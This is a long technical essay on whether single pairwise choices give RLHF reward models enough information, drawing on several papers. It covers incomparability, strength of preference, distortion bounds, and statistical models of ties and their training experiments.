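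They also concede that within a narrow task, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, so a single utility function may be adequate. The argument is therefore stronger for general assistants that advise on a person's life than for a model that summarises news articles. They grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a long list of comparisons would give little guidance in a new situation.

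### A choice model that permits abstention

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B and the probability of choosing B over A add up to one. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a broader model in which they can add up to less, and the remainder is the probability that the person abstains. This model can distinguish Priya, who picks A 30 per cent of the time, picks B 30 per cent of the time and otherwise declines to answer, from Omar, who never abstains and picks each half the time.

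In the model, a person weakly prefers A to B if they choose A at least half the time. Omar's even split is therefore a weak preference in both directions, which is a tie, while Priya has no preference in either direction. This distinguishes Omar from Priya without an improved draft, provided that the interface lets people abstain and they do so when the options are incomparable rather than tied.

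Zhou and colleagues impose several rules to keep choice, preference and abstention consistent. One is that a person never abstains between two copies of the same thing. Another is that if a person prefers one option to another but sometimes abstains between them, a chain of intermediate options must connect the two, and the person must never abstain between neighbors in the chain. For example, two very different candidates for a keynote speech could be connected by a list of speakers whose profiles change gradually from one to the other.

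Another rule, which is harder to accept, is that a person who prefers each of two options to a third must not abstain between those two. Zhou and colleagues use the example of indoor activities in Seoul in July. Under this rule, people who readily choose the zoo over the library, and the maze over the library, should also be able to choose between the zoo and the maze.

Priya is a counterexample. She readily prefers A to C and B to C, but can't choose between A and B. Knowing that draft C is plainly worse than both doesn't help her weigh accuracy against kindness, so the rule excludes one of the most common ways that incomparability arises.

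The model also has a difficulty with lotteries. Zhou and colleagues include gambles that reveal one of two responses at random, and compute the choice probabilities for a gamble by averaging over the draws. When a person chooses between two copies of an even gamble between A and B, half of the draws pair A with B if the copies are drawn independently, as the averaging formula implies. Any abstention between A and B then carries over to the choice between the copies, where the model's rules forbid it. The model therefore seems to need both copies to reveal the same response, since otherwise it would rule out abstention altogether.

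The paper mainly aims to show how much freedom designers of training algorithms have. It proves that any valid combination of reward and loss functions is compatible with any choice model in this family, so an algorithm like DPO doesn't have to depend on Bradley-Terry. That result alone doesn't let a system learn from an abstention, because the training examples are still triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with no place to record that someone declined to choose.

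### Asking for more than a comparison

Metz, who led the ratings experiment described earlier, also argues for changing what people can say. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and calls pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback". It classifies feedback along nine dimensions. These include whether the feedback judges a single behaviour or relates several, how many answers are possible (from two buttons to a continuous scale), and whether the person intends to evaluate behaviour, instruct the system, or describe something such as a rule.

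Metz and colleagues treat expressiveness as a measure of quality, defining it as how well the available feedback matches what the person intends to communicate. A user watching a household robot might want to say that it handled a duster dangerously near some glasses, or that wooden surfaces always need a special cleaner. The user can't convey either by clicking on the better of two videos. Metz and colleagues suggest measuring expressiveness by asking users how satisfied they are, or by offering several kinds of feedback and recording which ones they use.

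The framework would help some of the four people more than others. Relative feedback can take the value "equal", so Omar can report his tie. Absolute feedback can be negative, so Tom can mark all three drafts as bad. Maya was already well served. But the framework has no value for "can't compare", and it defines processed feedback as a map from behaviour to a real number. Priya could explain her difficulty in words, but the system would still have to turn her explanation into a number. The framework therefore allows much richer feedback than a click but still assumes complete preferences.

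This case is conceptual. Metz and colleagues hypothesize that people will find instructions and descriptions more expressive, especially if the person is an expert or the system is unskilled. They also list effort as a drawback, and accept that simple feedback can be right for a well-defined task such as loading a dishwasher.

### The reply that a system only needs a best option

Defenders of the choice model can grant that a click discards information and still deny that the loss matters. A system has to produce one response, so it only needs an option that no other option beats. Whether another option is tied with it or incomparable to it makes no difference.

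The reply is correct for a single decision among known options. Suppose the learned reward is higher for x than for y whenever the person prefers x to y, and the system picks the option with the highest reward. If the person preferred another option, that option would have a higher reward, which is impossible. So the system's pick is always maximal. With the fitted rewards of 0.76, 0 and −0.76, the system would send A+, and Priya would have no complaint. Omar would accept whichever of A and B it sent.

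The reply is weaker when the system has to generalise. A reward model is trained on comparisons like the one between A and B so that it can score responses nobody has compared. Suppose training on Omar's click on A leads the model to weight accuracy at 1.2 and kindness at 0.8. It then scores two new drafts, one with 4 for accuracy and 0 for kindness, the other with 0 and 5. Omar, who weights the two qualities equally, prefers the kind draft by 5 to 4, but the model scores the accurate one higher, by 4.8 to 4. His arbitrary pick between equals has led the model to rank the new drafts wrongly. More data would reduce such errors if his arbitrary picks went both ways, but a habit such as favouring the first or longer draft would keep pushing the weights in one direction.

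Training can also turn a small fitted difference into a near-certainty. If A and B began equally likely, the reward model scored A 0.2 higher than B, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of 0.05, the trained model would produce A about 55 times as often as B. Omar loses nothing from any one answer, but Priya may, because a system with many users would settle, for all of them, a question she regards as open.

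The reply also assumes that the system must pick one of the drafts. An assistant can often show two drafts, ask a question or decline instead. Asking Omar about accuracy and kindness would waste his time, but the assistant might show Priya both A and B and let her decide. For Tom, even the best of the three drafts is unfit to send. To choose sensibly among these actions, the system must be able to tell the three people apart, which it can't do from their identical clicks on A.

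Pooling feedback can also misrepresent which draft more people prefer. If three people who strictly prefer B join the original four, the clicks favour A by four to three. But only Maya and Tom prefer A to B, while Omar and Priya just happened to click on A, so strict preferences favour B by three to two. In a large group these chance clicks tend to even out, unless the layout of the page or the length of the drafts nudges the undecided people the same way.

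## The case that even full rankings are too little

An annotator who ranks every draft for every prompt without error gives a developer more information than one who only picks a favourite. But even that ranking doesn't record how much better one draft is than another. Some researchers think this omission is the main problem, and that replacing single choices with complete rankings wouldn't fix it.

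### Order and strength

Preference information is ordinal if it shows only which options are better than others, and cardinal if it also shows by how much. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C give the same ranking as rewards of 10, 2 and 0, although A's lead over B is eight times as large in the second set.

A ranking is enough to pick the best of three known drafts, but strength of preference matters when outcomes are uncertain, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out. If drafts A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, an even chance of A or C is worth 1.5 on average, which is less than B. If the rewards are 10, 2 and 0, the ranking is the same, but the gamble is worth 5, which is more than B.

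Training a language model involves similar trade-offs, because one change affects the answers to many prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27 per cent of prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Suppose a developer has to adopt one of two answering styles, A or B, for ten prompts.

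| Prompts | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six routine prompts | 2 | 1 | A |
| Four difficult prompts | 2 | 8 | B |
| Average of all ten | 2 | 3.8 | |

A wins six comparisons out of ten, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled results scores A higher, by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But B is worth nearly twice as much on average. If B were worth 3 instead of 8 on the difficult prompts, its average would be 1.8 and A would be the right choice, but every comparison would have the same result.

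In their general proof, Whitfill and Slocum take two models, each better on one of two prompts, and two possible sets of preferences that agree on the better response to each prompt but differ on which prompt matters more. Both sets produce identical comparisons, so an algorithm given only comparisons must select the same model in both cases, and in one of them that model is the wrong choice.

### Queries as voters

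In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how large the loss can be. They consider tasks such as trip planning and open-ended research, where no program can check the answer and developers rely on human judgement.

They picture a language model as a fixed stock of strategies, acquired during its initial training on text, plus a router that assigns a strategy to each query. Further training changes only the router. This is a simplification, but they cite evidence for it, such as reasoning behaviours in models that have had no further training. The router has limited capacity, so it sorts a huge number of queries into far fewer internal categories and treats every query in a category alike.

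This arrangement resembles an election in which each query is a voter, each strategy is a candidate, and each category is a district whose winning strategy answers all of its queries. Earlier work treated disagreeing annotators as the voters. Here the conflict is between queries, so it arises even if all the annotators agree.

The training algorithm can request any number of comparisons between any two strategies on any query, at any point in training. Each comparison correctly identifies which strategy's response has the higher utility. Together, the comparisons amount to an error-free ranking of all the strategies for every query. Zhao and colleagues then measure distortion, the best average utility that any available router could achieve divided by the average utility that the trained model achieves.

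They prove that for every starting model and training algorithm, some utility function produces a distortion of Ω(√m), where m is the number of strategies. This means the distortion grows at least in proportion to √m, with an unspecified constant. The result holds even if every query's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

The proof fixes the rankings first and the utilities afterwards. Suppose there are 100 strategies and, for simplicity, a single category, with the queries divided into ten equal groups. Queries in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, queries in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on, with the remaining strategies in numerical order. The algorithm receives these rankings and chooses a strategy or a random mixture of several. Because the probabilities add up to one, at least one of the ten top-ranked strategies, say strategy 7, gets a probability of no more than 0.1.

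Now choose utilities that fit the rankings but make this decision as costly as possible. Queries in group 7 value strategy 7 at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. All other queries are nearly indifferent and value each strategy at about 0.01. The trained model's average utility is at most about

0.1 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019,

whereas always using strategy 7 would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51.

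Zhao and colleagues show that a cleverer router cannot avoid the problem by sending each group to its own favourite. If there are enough queries, they can be divided into groups so that every available router spreads each group almost evenly over the categories. The proof assigns queries to groups at random and shows that the result can have this property.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that for each algorithm there is a utility function under which it does badly, but not how often real tasks resemble that function. The algorithm does badly when a minority of queries have a great deal at stake and almost any strategy will do for the rest. A general assistant's work plausibly fits this description, but nobody has measured whether its stakes are as lopsided as in the proof.

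### Why reasoning might suffer most

Zhao and colleagues argue that the most vulnerable strategies are robust ones, which do well on every query but are rarely the best on any. The numbers below follow the pattern of their example.

| Query | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Borda score | 4 | 2 | 3 |

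The Borda count is a voting rule that here awards two points for first place and one for second. It elects A, although C has the highest total. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why this matters for reward models. If the data are unlimited and the model can give each option any score, a Bradley-Terry fit makes each option's average predicted win rate equal its actual one:

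average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z).

The left side rises with r(y), so options with higher average win rates get higher rewards, which gives the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable compromises. C is such a compromise and still loses, because the ranks don't show how narrowly it came second.

Zhao and colleagues consider backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck or abandon a line of reasoning, a robust strategy of this kind. They found that most of the backtracking in a sample of DeepSeek R1's answers served no purpose, and they suggest that the model backtracks habitually because it can't tell in advance when it will need to. To see how annotators would react, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and compared two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro,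 standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

The experiment used a simulated annotator and left out the cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. But even with those cases included, backtracking could be chosen less often. Suppose a direct strategy solves 70 per cent of problems, and backtracking solves the same problems plus another 20 per cent. An annotator who puts correctness first and brevity second will pick the direct answer on 70 per cent of problems and the backtracking answer on 20 per cent.

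The annotator's rankings don't determine whether backtracking is worthwhile, even if a reward model that scores finished responses can learn a large bonus b for correctness and a small penalty c for backtracking. Backtracking is worthwhile if 0.2b > c, but the rankings establish only that b > c > 0. They fit both a penalty of one tenth of the bonus, which would favour backtracking, and a penalty of half the bonus, which would favour the direct strategy.

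### Scores, sliders and degrees of preference

One remedy is to add some numbers to the rankings. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which distortion stays below a constant if the number of numerical questions grows in proportion to (log m)², where m is the number of strategies. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would only quadruple the number of questions. They suggest that annotators could flag especially poor responses or state the size of a preference. Annotators could also declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, but Zhao and colleagues think this suits only tasks with a coarse standard of success, such as pass or fail.

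Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice between two robot trajectories, P and Q, with a slider. In their error-free model, the slider's position is

ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (α · δ),

cut off at −1 and 1. Here δ is the largest reward gap between any two trajectories, and α is the fraction of that gap at which the person pushes the slider all the way. A choice of P gives only the inequality r(P) ≥ r(Q), but a slider position between the two ends gives an equation. If someone moves the slider to 0.2 for one pair and 0.8 for another, the second gap is four times the first.

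In simulated driving, a system that picked informative questions learned the person's weights more accurately from 20 slider answers than from 20 answers of "better", "worse" or "about equal". The cosine similarity to the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 without it. The slider improved the resulting driving less, from 97 to 100 per cent of the attainable reward. Wilde and colleagues also ran two studies, in which 18 and 14 people taught a robot how to serve a drink. The slider data predicted the participants' later answers better, but participants didn't rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher, and they found the three-way choice easier. Extra information about the strength of a preference therefore need not change the best action.

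Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay, hypothetically, to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. They then trained models to match the amounts by minimising

(r(new response) − r(old response) − payment)².

In a small test, annotators stated which of two whole models they preferred. The payment method favoured the preferred model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. In a full training run, the payment method scored 51.6 per cent on held-out comparisons and DPO scored 51.1 per cent. When each comparison was weighted by the payment, the scores were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. The payment method did worse on differences of style, as expected if it gave up small improvements for larger ones. These gains are encouraging but modest, and money is a common scale only if a dollar is worth about the same to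 each annotator.

Many datasets already contain a simpler measure of preference strength, in which annotators mark one response as "slightly better" or "significantly better". For Llama 2, Meta's researchers experimented with requiring reward margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that such margins are not based on any model of human judgement, and they instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. If the boundary for "much better" is a reward gap of 2, for example, their model gives an annotator a 0.50 probability of choosing that grade when the true gap is 2, and 0.18 when it is 0.5. Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85 per cent of the time.

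Strong preferences also seem to be more stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when people repeated their comparisons, they chose the same side 73.9 per cent of the time if they had first answered "much better" and 58.6 per cent if they had answered "slightly better". But grades only sort the gaps between responses into bands. If an annotator marks both a missing answer and a dangerous one as "much worse", the grades don't show that one matters far more.

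### What mistakes can reveal

Defenders of comparisons have a good reply, which is that real annotators make mistakes, and the frequency of their mistakes contains information about strength. If p is the probability of picking A over B, the Bradley-Terry formula can be rearranged as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · (r(A) − r(B)).

With β at 1, for example, picking A 73 per cent of the time implies a reward gap of 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind determine the size of every reward gap, whereas error-free comparisons may reveal little more than the order of the options.

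Across the ten prompts, with β at 1, the annotator picks A in 73 per cent of the routine comparisons and almost never in the difficult ones, so B wins 56 per cent overall. With β at 3, the annotator makes fewer mistakes and A wins 57 per cent. In both cases, a developer who analyses each prompt separately can recover the correct gaps, given enough repeated answers.

Measuring a large gap takes a great many comparisons. In 1,000 comparisons, a gap of 6 produces about two or three mistakes and a gap of 5 about seven. With one label per pair, a reward model has to estimate these frequencies by generalising from similar pairs.

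The calculation also assumes that β is the same for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that fixes an obvious spelling error with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the formula would treat the improvements as equally important. The same problem affects backtracking if annotators slightly but consistently prefer shorter answers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested HelpSteer3, a dataset with graded preferences, and found that when some annotators expressed a stronger preference, another annotator whose answer had been held out was more likely to agree with them. As the paper acknowledges, this result can't distinguish a larger reward gap from a comparison that is easier to judge.

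Whitfill and Slocum also note that the stated payments don't follow a logistic distribution, and they count this against Bradley-Terry. This is weak evidence, because the model's logistic assumption applies to errors on a given pair, not to how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

Zhao and colleagues raise a deeper problem about the form of the noise. Suppose a person picks A over B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is the utility that the developer wants to maximise. On one query the person picks A 90 per cent of the time, and on another they pick B 90 per cent of the time. The utilities of A and B could be 0.9 and 0.1 on the first query but only 0.001 and 0.009 on the second, since dividing both by 100 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A is then much better overall, but B would be if the scales of the two queries were swapped. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under this form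 of noise, distortion can grow in proportion to m even when the algorithm knows every choice probability exactly.

This form is the Boltzmann model with r equal to the logarithm of u. Because r and u describe the same choices, a developer can't tell from those choices which one to average across queries. The defenders must therefore also assume that the quantity governing people's mistakes is the one worth averaging.

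Finally, the frequencies must come from one person, or from people with the same rewards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let every user follow a Boltzmann model with utilities between 0 and 1, but let the utilities differ between users. If each user supplies only one comparison, every training method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

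even with infinitely many users. This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and it approaches 1, meaning no loss, as β approaches 0. For large β, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice this minimum. More careful users make the guarantee worse, because their choices contain fewer of the mistakes that reveal how much they care.

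## Can a model learn that several options are equally good?

Omar values drafts A and B equally but has to click on one of them. Suppose a system starts out thinking it equally likely that his rewards for A, B and C are 2, 2 and 0, which is a tie, or 2, 0 and 0, like Maya's. A click on A has probability 0.47 under the tie and 0.79 under Maya's rewards, because under the tie he is just as likely to click on B. If he clicks on A, the system therefore lowers its probability for the tie from 0.5 to 0.37, even though the tie is correct.

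A later click on B corrects the error. That click has probability 0.47 under the tie and 0.11 under Maya's rewards, so it raises the probability of the tie to 0.72. After two clicks on each draft, that probability is 0.87.

How much the first click misleads depends on which alternatives the system includes. Suppose it also includes the possibility that the person likes only B, with rewards of 0, 2 and 0, and assigns each of the three possibilities a starting probability of one third. A click on A then mainly lowers the probability that the person likes only B, and the probability of a tie barely changes, from 0.33 to 0.34. If there are only two drafts, and each is equally likely to be better by any given margin, a first click on A has probability one half whether or not they tie, so it provides no evidence about a tie.

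Repeated clicks can show that two rewards are close but can't prove that they are equal. If Omar's answers split evenly between A and B, it takes nearly 400 of them to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rewards differ by less than 0.2. Letting him say that the drafts are equally good would take far fewer answers.

### "Both" as an answer

Defenders of the choice model can add this answer to the choice set. Omar now picks from "A", "B" and "both", where "both" stands for a coin toss between the two drafts, with an average reward of (r(A) + r(B))/2. A perfectly rational person says "both" only if

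(r(A) + r(B))/2 ≥ r(A) and (r(A) + r(B))/2 ≥ r(B).

The first inequality simplifies to r(B) ≥ r(A) and the second to r(A) ≥ r(B), so the two rewards must be equal. Draft A scores 2 for accuracy and B scores 2 for kindness, so "both" implies that Omar gives the two qualities equal weight, whereas a click on A implies only that he gives accuracy at least as much weight.

For someone who makes mistakes, let d be the reward gap r(A) − r(B), and set β to 1. The Boltzmann formula gives "both" the probability

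exp((r(A) + r(B))/2) / [exp(r(A)) + exp((r(A) + r(B))/2) + exp(r(B))].

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator leaves

P("both") = 1 / (e^(d/2) + 1 + e^(−d/2)).

| Reward gap d | P("A") | P("both") | P("B") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The probability of "both" is highest when the rewards are equal, as it should be, but even then it is only one third. A higher β doesn't help, because it multiplies the difference between the rewards, which is zero. However carefully Omar judges two equally good drafts, the model predicts that he will name a winner two times out of three. A coin toss between those drafts is worth exactly as much as either one, so someone who cares only about which draft gets sent has no reason to prefer the accurate answer, "both".

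### Two older models of ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties long before RLHF. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe the two best-known versions. In Davidson's model, from 1970,

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + ν + e^(−d/2)),

where ν is a parameter that can be zero or more. With ν fixed at 1, this is exactly the formula for "both". (Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this formula has ν, so the same case has a value of one half in their notation.) The coin-toss encoding therefore reproduces an established model of ties, with its one adjustable part held fixed.

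Davidson derived the formula differently. He kept the Bradley-Terry ratio of the two win probabilities, P(A)/P(B) = e^d, and assumed that the probability of a tie is ν times their geometric mean.

People differ in how readily they declare a tie, and a system can allow for this by estimating ν from the data. When two options are equally good, the probability of a tie is ν/(2 + ν). This is zero at ν = 0, which is the Bradley-Terry model, one third at ν = 1, one half at ν = 2 and 0.8 at ν = 8. Someone who feels obliged to pick a winner has a low ν. The choice model can include ν by adding log ν to the reward of "both". This goes slightly beyond the original recipe, in which an answer's reward depends only on the behaviours it stands for, because the bonus is attached to the answer itself.

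At ν = 2 the model has a simple interpretation. The probabilities of "A", a tie and "B" become

σ(d/2)², 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) and σ(−d/2)².

These are the probabilities for someone who makes two independent Bradley-Terry picks, each with half the usual β, and reports a tie when the picks disagree. In this case, combining two single choices is enough to model ties.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, starts from the limits of perception. A judge perceives the reward gap with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α. The probabilities are

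P(A) = σ(d − α) and P(B) = σ(−d − α),

and the remainder is the probability of a tie. A threshold of log 3, about 1.1, makes equally good options tie half the time, as Davidson's model does at ν = 2.

A tie means different things in the two models. If the judge makes no errors, the coin-toss model allows ties only between options that are exactly equal, while Rao and Kupper's model still produces a tie whenever the gap is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three drafts are worth 2, 1.4 and 0.8. Rao and Kupper's judge ties the first draft with the second and the second with the third, but prefers the first to the third. A system that treated ties as equalities would conclude from the two ties that all three drafts are equal, which contradicts the judge's preference for the first over the third.

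Rao and Kupper's model also doesn't fit the simple recipe for enlarging a choice set. If each answer is one option that stands for a fixed mixture of behaviours, the Boltzmann formula makes the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities proportional to the difference in their rewards, so doubling the difference should double the log. With a threshold of log 3, Rao and Kupper's judge picks A 4.4 times as often as B when the reward gap is 1, and 16.5 times as often when the gap is 2. The log of the ratio slightly less than doubles. So the recipe covers one of the standard models of ties but not the other. Neither model has a separate outcome for people like Priya, who can't compare the two drafts.

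### Dropping ties and splitting them

Many developers avoid the question by discarding close pairs. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 left out pairs with similar responses, and that the developers of Qwen2 paired only the best and worst of several responses. Other developers make annotators pick a winner. If they pick at random between tied responses, each side wins about half the time.

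The effect on the learned rewards depends on which model of ties is true. The table shows the reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from unlimited data if equally good options tie half the time.

| True gap | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, ties split | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
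| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 5.05 | 3.51 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties wastes data but leaves the estimates correct, because the ratio of wins to losses is the same as in Bradley-Terry. Splitting ties halves every estimated gap between options. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties exaggerates the gaps, while splitting ties shrinks them.

None of these errors puts two options in the wrong order. A developer can easily correct for halved gaps by halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Rao-Kupper errors are harder to correct because they are uneven. Splitting ties shrinks a gap of 0.5 by about a quarter but a gap of 4 by only an eighth. This unevenness matters when training has to trade a small improvement on one prompt against a large one on another.

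Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the shrinkage for Rao and Kupper's model. With θ = e^α, the learned gap is

d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))].

The error is at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.51 for the threshold in the table. The result assumes that annotators break ties at random rather than by a habit such as clicking the first draft.

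### Experiments with tie models

Liu and colleagues had no large set of ties labelled by people, so they used two language models to find ties in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of more than 160,000 comparisons. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553. They then trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on mixtures with different shares of ties, using either ordinary DPO or a version based on Rao and Kupper's model. The same two language models judged the results. The Rao-Kupper version's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties and was significantly above 50 per cent when every training pair was a tie.

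That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. DPO measures rewards by how far the model has moved from the reference model, so if training began there, as is standard, every reward gap started at zero. A zero gap already fits a tie as well as possible, so the tie version had nothing to learn. In that case, the experiment compared an essentially untrained model with one that ordinary DPO had trained on arbitrary labels. It would show that training on arbitrary labels does harm, but not that the tie version learned anything useful from the ties.

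Another experiment kept the original labels and tested a correction for the shrinkage. A very small model's accuracy on test comparisons rose from 53.3 to 60.4 per cent. The larger model beat ordinary DPO in 56 per cent of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge, and in 54 per cent with Qwen2.

It isn't clear that these gains came from removing the bias. As the paper describes it, the correction enlarges the model's reward gap before the loss compares that gap with the label, so the model can match the labels with a smaller gap. At θ = 5, the value used for the larger model, ordinary training would shrink a true gap of 1 to 0.58, and the correction would shrink it further, to 0.33. Smaller gaps make training gentler, which may explain the improvement.

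In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues had a translation model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English.

Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, so Chen and colleagues labelled the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner in each tied pair. Adding the tied pairs this way made the translations worse at nearly every level of drift from the starting model. When they instead labelled the pairs as ties and replaced Bradley-Terry with either tie model, translation quality was about the same as with clear pairs alone, and the model drifted less. They found the same pattern in a summarisation task, where about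 15 per cent of the pairs were ties.

They also tested whether the trained models could recognise ties among new translations. In the table, the models use Rao and Kupper's rule to classify each pair as tied or not. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of the learned reward gap.

| Training pairs | Model of preferences | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Reward gap on tied pairs |
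|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Bradley-Terry | 87.1% | 33.1% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Clear and tied | Bradley-Terry | 72.0% | 62.1% | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Clear and tied | Rao-Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The first row is the best evidence that dropping ties harms the model. The average gap is close to zero only because large errors in both directions cancel. For individual pairs of nearly equal translations, the model usually gave one a probability close to 1 of being better. Davidson's version avoided this overconfidence about as well as Rao and Kupper's. Under its own rule, it correctly identified 79.6 per cent of clear pairs and 67.9 per cent of tied ones.

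This false confidence did not make the translations worse, which fits the defenders' reply that a system only needs a best option. However, the test relies on BLEURT to define a tie. Chen and colleagues note that when they wrote, no substantial preference dataset had human-labelled ties, and annotation guidelines typically excluded ties.

Splitting ties evenly has had less effect. *RENEW* (2026), a study of world models (programs that predict how an environment will change), compared dropping ties with giving each side a label of one half. The preferences came from an automatic judge that knew the right answer. Across three puzzle environments and two training methods, the differences were small and neither approach was consistently better. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, for example, including ties reduced one method's average error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the other's from 0.078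 to 0.085, and the confidence intervals overlapped for both methods.

### Ties that correct bad habits

Ties may be most useful for teaching a model which features to ignore. If annotators tend to prefer longer responses, a model can learn to score longer responses higher regardless of quality, and more comparisons of the same kind won't correct this. A tie between a long response and a short one of the same quality is direct evidence that length doesn't matter.

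Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build ties for this purpose. They take a preferred response, change only its irrelevant features, and pair the two versions. Each version is equally likely to be labelled the winner, so the method works with ordinary DPO. They cite an earlier 2026 paper, with some of the same authors, as showing that such ties reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features. In this paper, they study which ties to use.

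If m is the model's current reward gap between the two versions, training on the tie pushes the gap towards zero with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2). That factor is 0 when the model already scores the two versions equally, 0.10 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.76 at a gap of 2. The most useful ties therefore tend to be those that the model gets most wrong, and a developer can find them by scoring each pair once.

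Experiments tested this on a language model with one billion parameters. In one task, the model recommended hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some random variation determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, did not affect quality but were correlated with it in the training data. That correlation was reversed in the test data. With 500 ties, the model chose the better hotel 92.1 per cent of the time if the ties were those with the largest gaps, and 74.6 per cent if they were a random sample. In a second task, safe responses usually contained more emojis in the training data and fewer in the test data. The corresponding scores were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent.

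These results are compatible with the decline that Chen and colleagues saw when they added ties to ordinary DPO. Their tied pairs each had a fixed winner based on a tiny difference in score, whereas here each version wins equally often. The tests also differ, because Moya and colleagues deliberately reversed the correlations the model had learned. Both of their language tasks were artificial, and they don't show how to construct reliable ties from natural data. Ties reported by annotators are one possible source, but two responses that a person finds equally good may differ in relevant ways that balance out.

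### Do reward models score equals equally?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models directly. Of its 1,865 prompts, 102 have several equally correct answers. One of these is a request for a color of the rainbow, with seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

The ties score has two parts. A reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the margin between correct and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. A model that gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8 and a wrong answer 1.0 passes both parts. If it gives them 6.0, 2.0 and 1.5, both correct answers still score above the wrong one, but "red" leads "green" by 4.0, while "green" leads the wrong answer by only 0.5. Reinforcement learning would then push a language model to say "red" every time.

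Ordinary reward models do fairly well. The model with the highest overall score, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, got 81.2 out of 100 on ties. Malik and colleagues also trained their own Bradley-Terry models on pairs with one chosen and one rejected response, and the one with the best overall score got 88.3 on ties. These results support the defenders of single-choice feedback. A reward model can learn to score equally good answers about equally without any ties in its training data, presumably because arbitrary preferences cancel out across many similar pairs.

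But the result depends heavily on the starting language model and the training settings. With the same combined training data, Malik and colleagues' reward models scored 60.6 on ties when they started from one language model, 76.4 from a second and 87.6 from a third, all of similar size. At a high learning rate, the ties score fell from 40.3 after one pass through the data to 31.1 after three, while at lower rates extra passes usually raised it. The questions are simpler than Omar's choice between accuracy and kindness, since any color of the rainbow is plainly as correct as any other.

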